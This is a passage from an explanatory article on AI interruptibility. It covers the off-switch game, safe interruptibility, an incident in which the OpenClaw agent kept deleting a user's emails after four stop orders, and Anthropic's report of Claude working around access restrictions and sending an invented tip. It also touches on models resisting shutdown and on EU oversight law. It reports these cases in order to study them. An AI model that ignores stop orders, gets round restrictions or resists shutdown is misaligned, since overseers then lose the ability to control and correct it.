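| Defer to a judge who also refuses 10% of good actions | 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 20 | 3.74 |

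With a perfect judge, the robot does best by deferring. If the person allows the action, it must be a good one, and the robot gets to carry it out. If the person presses the switch, the action must have been bad, and by the robot's own standard it is better off not having done it. The general formula for the robot's incentive to defer is:

incentive = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the expected value, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. In the example, the incentive is 8 − 4 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the incentive is never negative with a perfect judge, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This uncertainty gives the robot its reason to accept a stop. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, deferring to a perfect judge would gain it nothing, and deferring to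 an imperfect one could only reduce the expected value.

The person's decision must also depend on what the action is worth. If the person allowed or stopped actions by tossing a coin, the decision would give the robot no information about the action's worth. Deferring would then be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Deferring to the judge who stops 13.6 percent of bad actions is still better for the robot than acting immediately, but only by 0.54. That advantage would disappear if waiting lowered the payoff by more than 0.54, or if the judge wrongly refused more than 6.8 percent of good actions. A robot designed only to help would then have a reason to bypass the judge. Careless approval therefore lets bad actions through and weakens the robot's reason to ask.

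Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Its designers should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler cannot judge whether something is wrong.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a formula that sets these considerations against each other:

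incentive = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, so the first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgment. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if those corrections were random.

A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants chooses badly and becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, so designers should not simply make robots very uncertain. An overconfident robot, however, defers too rarely. Suppose the robot in the example wrongly believes that the action is 99 percent likely to be good. It then expects to gain only 0.2 by deferring to a perfect judge, when the true gain is 4. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, it will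 not ask. The game gives a formal reason for a problem that also affected Fong's robot and Waymo's cars.

### Objections to the model

The game assumes that the robot's goal is already to do what is best for the person, which leaves out much of the difficulty. The theorem shows when deferring would make sense for such a robot, but it does not explain how to train a language model, because language models are not built with an explicit estimate of what their users value.

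The specific formulas also depend on simplified mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and error and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Another assumption is that the person knows how good the action is. A user who has to approve a script may know much less about it than the agent that wrote it, so the agent could reasonably expect the user to stop a good action or allow a bad one. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version of the game with incomplete information.

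Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation, that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot could learn about the goal in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Critics call a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can from a person, it learns nothing new from that person's objections. Deferring no longer helps, even if the agent is still uncertain, so it acts on its own best estimate. This would be especially worrying if the agent had learned the wrong thing, because it would stop deferring just when someone needed to correct it.

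The game also has only one decision, made before anything has happened, so switching off has a value of zero. Stopping an agent partway through a task may have a negative value, because it can leave a mess. If that value were −5 in the example, deferring to a perfect judge would be worth 7, which is still better than acting. But if finishing a bad action would do less harm than leaving it half done, even a perfect judge would let the agent finish.

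### Interruptions and learning

The off-switch game concerns an agent's incentives when a person might stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, considers what an agent learns when people stop it repeatedly. Suppose a delivery robot learns by trial and error, earning a reward for each package, and its supervisor stops it whenever it gets too close to a staircase. Because the robot loses a reward each time, it might learn to avoid the stairs, as the supervisor wants, but it might also learn to avoid the supervisor.

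According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong treated each interruption as forcing the robot to behave differently for a while. They showed that interruptions do not affect what off-policy learning methods learn, provided the interruptions stay within certain limits on how often they occur. These methods can estimate how well the best behavior would do even while the robot is doing something else. A robot that uses one learns the same behavior as it would without interruptions, so the interruptions do not teach it to avoid the supervisor.

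Safe interruptibility protects the supervisor's ability to stop the robot, but the interruptions do not correct the robot's goal or teach it to avoid the stairs. If the reward ignores the danger, the robot will keep heading for the staircase, and the supervisor will have to keep stopping it.

The result applies to AI agents mainly during training, since a model does not usually change each time a user stops it. But if a developer trained a model on recorded sessions and counted every stopped session as a failure, the model might learn to make people less likely to stop it, either by doing better work or by making its work harder to follow.

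### An agent that kept deleting emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway, and she could not stop it from her phone.

A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows Yue's attempts to intervene. At 6:00 p.m., she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, then repeated the order in capital letters at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which contained a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the computer that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had not stopped until she killed all the processes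 there. By then, it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue traced the problem to compaction, in which an agent's software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Her large inbox triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this was misleading because that inbox had apparently never been large enough to trigger compaction.

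The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails but not why it ignored four messages. The software may have held the messages until the current job was finished, in which case the developers would need to deliver them sooner. If the model instead received them and carried on, as it may have, it would need to respond to them differently.

A stop control outside the model would work in both cases. Yue eventually stopped the agent by killing its process, which does not depend on the model reading a message or agreeing with it. A button on her phone that did the same thing could have saved many of the emails. If the agent had been permitted only to read and label emails, compaction could not have removed that limit. The agent later told Yue that it had saved a rule to its memory and would in future get explicit approval for its plan before acting. The saved rule may last longer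 than an instruction in a conversation, but the model still has to read and follow it.

One incident involving an early user of a new kind of software does not show how often people lose control of their agents. Yue had more relevant expertise than most users and had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She called the incident a "rookie mistake", but a user with less technical knowledge might not have known how to end the processes.

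### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Nobody can watch an agent all the time, so people also rely on it to stop by itself when it reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did not. The company sorted them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
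- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

In the last two categories, Claude got around a restriction when it could have stopped and reported that it was unable to continue. As far as the report's categories show, Claude was not defying an order to stop. These cases are still relevant to directability, because a restriction is a way of telling an agent in advance where to stop. An agent that has learned to overcome obstacles may treat a restriction as another obstacle, especially if it was rewarded in training for finishing the task.

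Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Some involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. In one, Claude sent a police department an invented tip, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026).

Rijo notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report therefore shows that Claude sometimes works around restrictions but not how often. Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026, when it was too late to interrupt the actions.

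Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. Cutting off access, like killing a process, works whether or not the model cooperates. The new tools blocked every case described in the report, but this is a limited test because Anthropic already knew about those cases.

The Jerusalem Post reported that models from Anthropic and other developers resisted being shut down or replaced in some tests in 2025. Anthropic says it has since removed this behavior from its newer models, according to Gulf News.

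### What European law requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and be able to disregard or reverse its output.

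The article also requires a way to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An agent that stopped after rejecting half of a batch of applicants, with no record of which ones it had considered, would arguably not be in a safe state, but the article does not define the term for particular systems. It also sets no time limit, unlike California's rules for driverless cars, so a company would have to work out how quickly its stop button must take effect.

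Organizations that use high-risk systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This partly addresses Mirsky and colleagues' concern about handing control to someone unable to use it.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, they will not cover most personal assistants. Article 14 will require a stop procedure for an agent that screens job applications, but generally not for one that only tidies its user's inbox.
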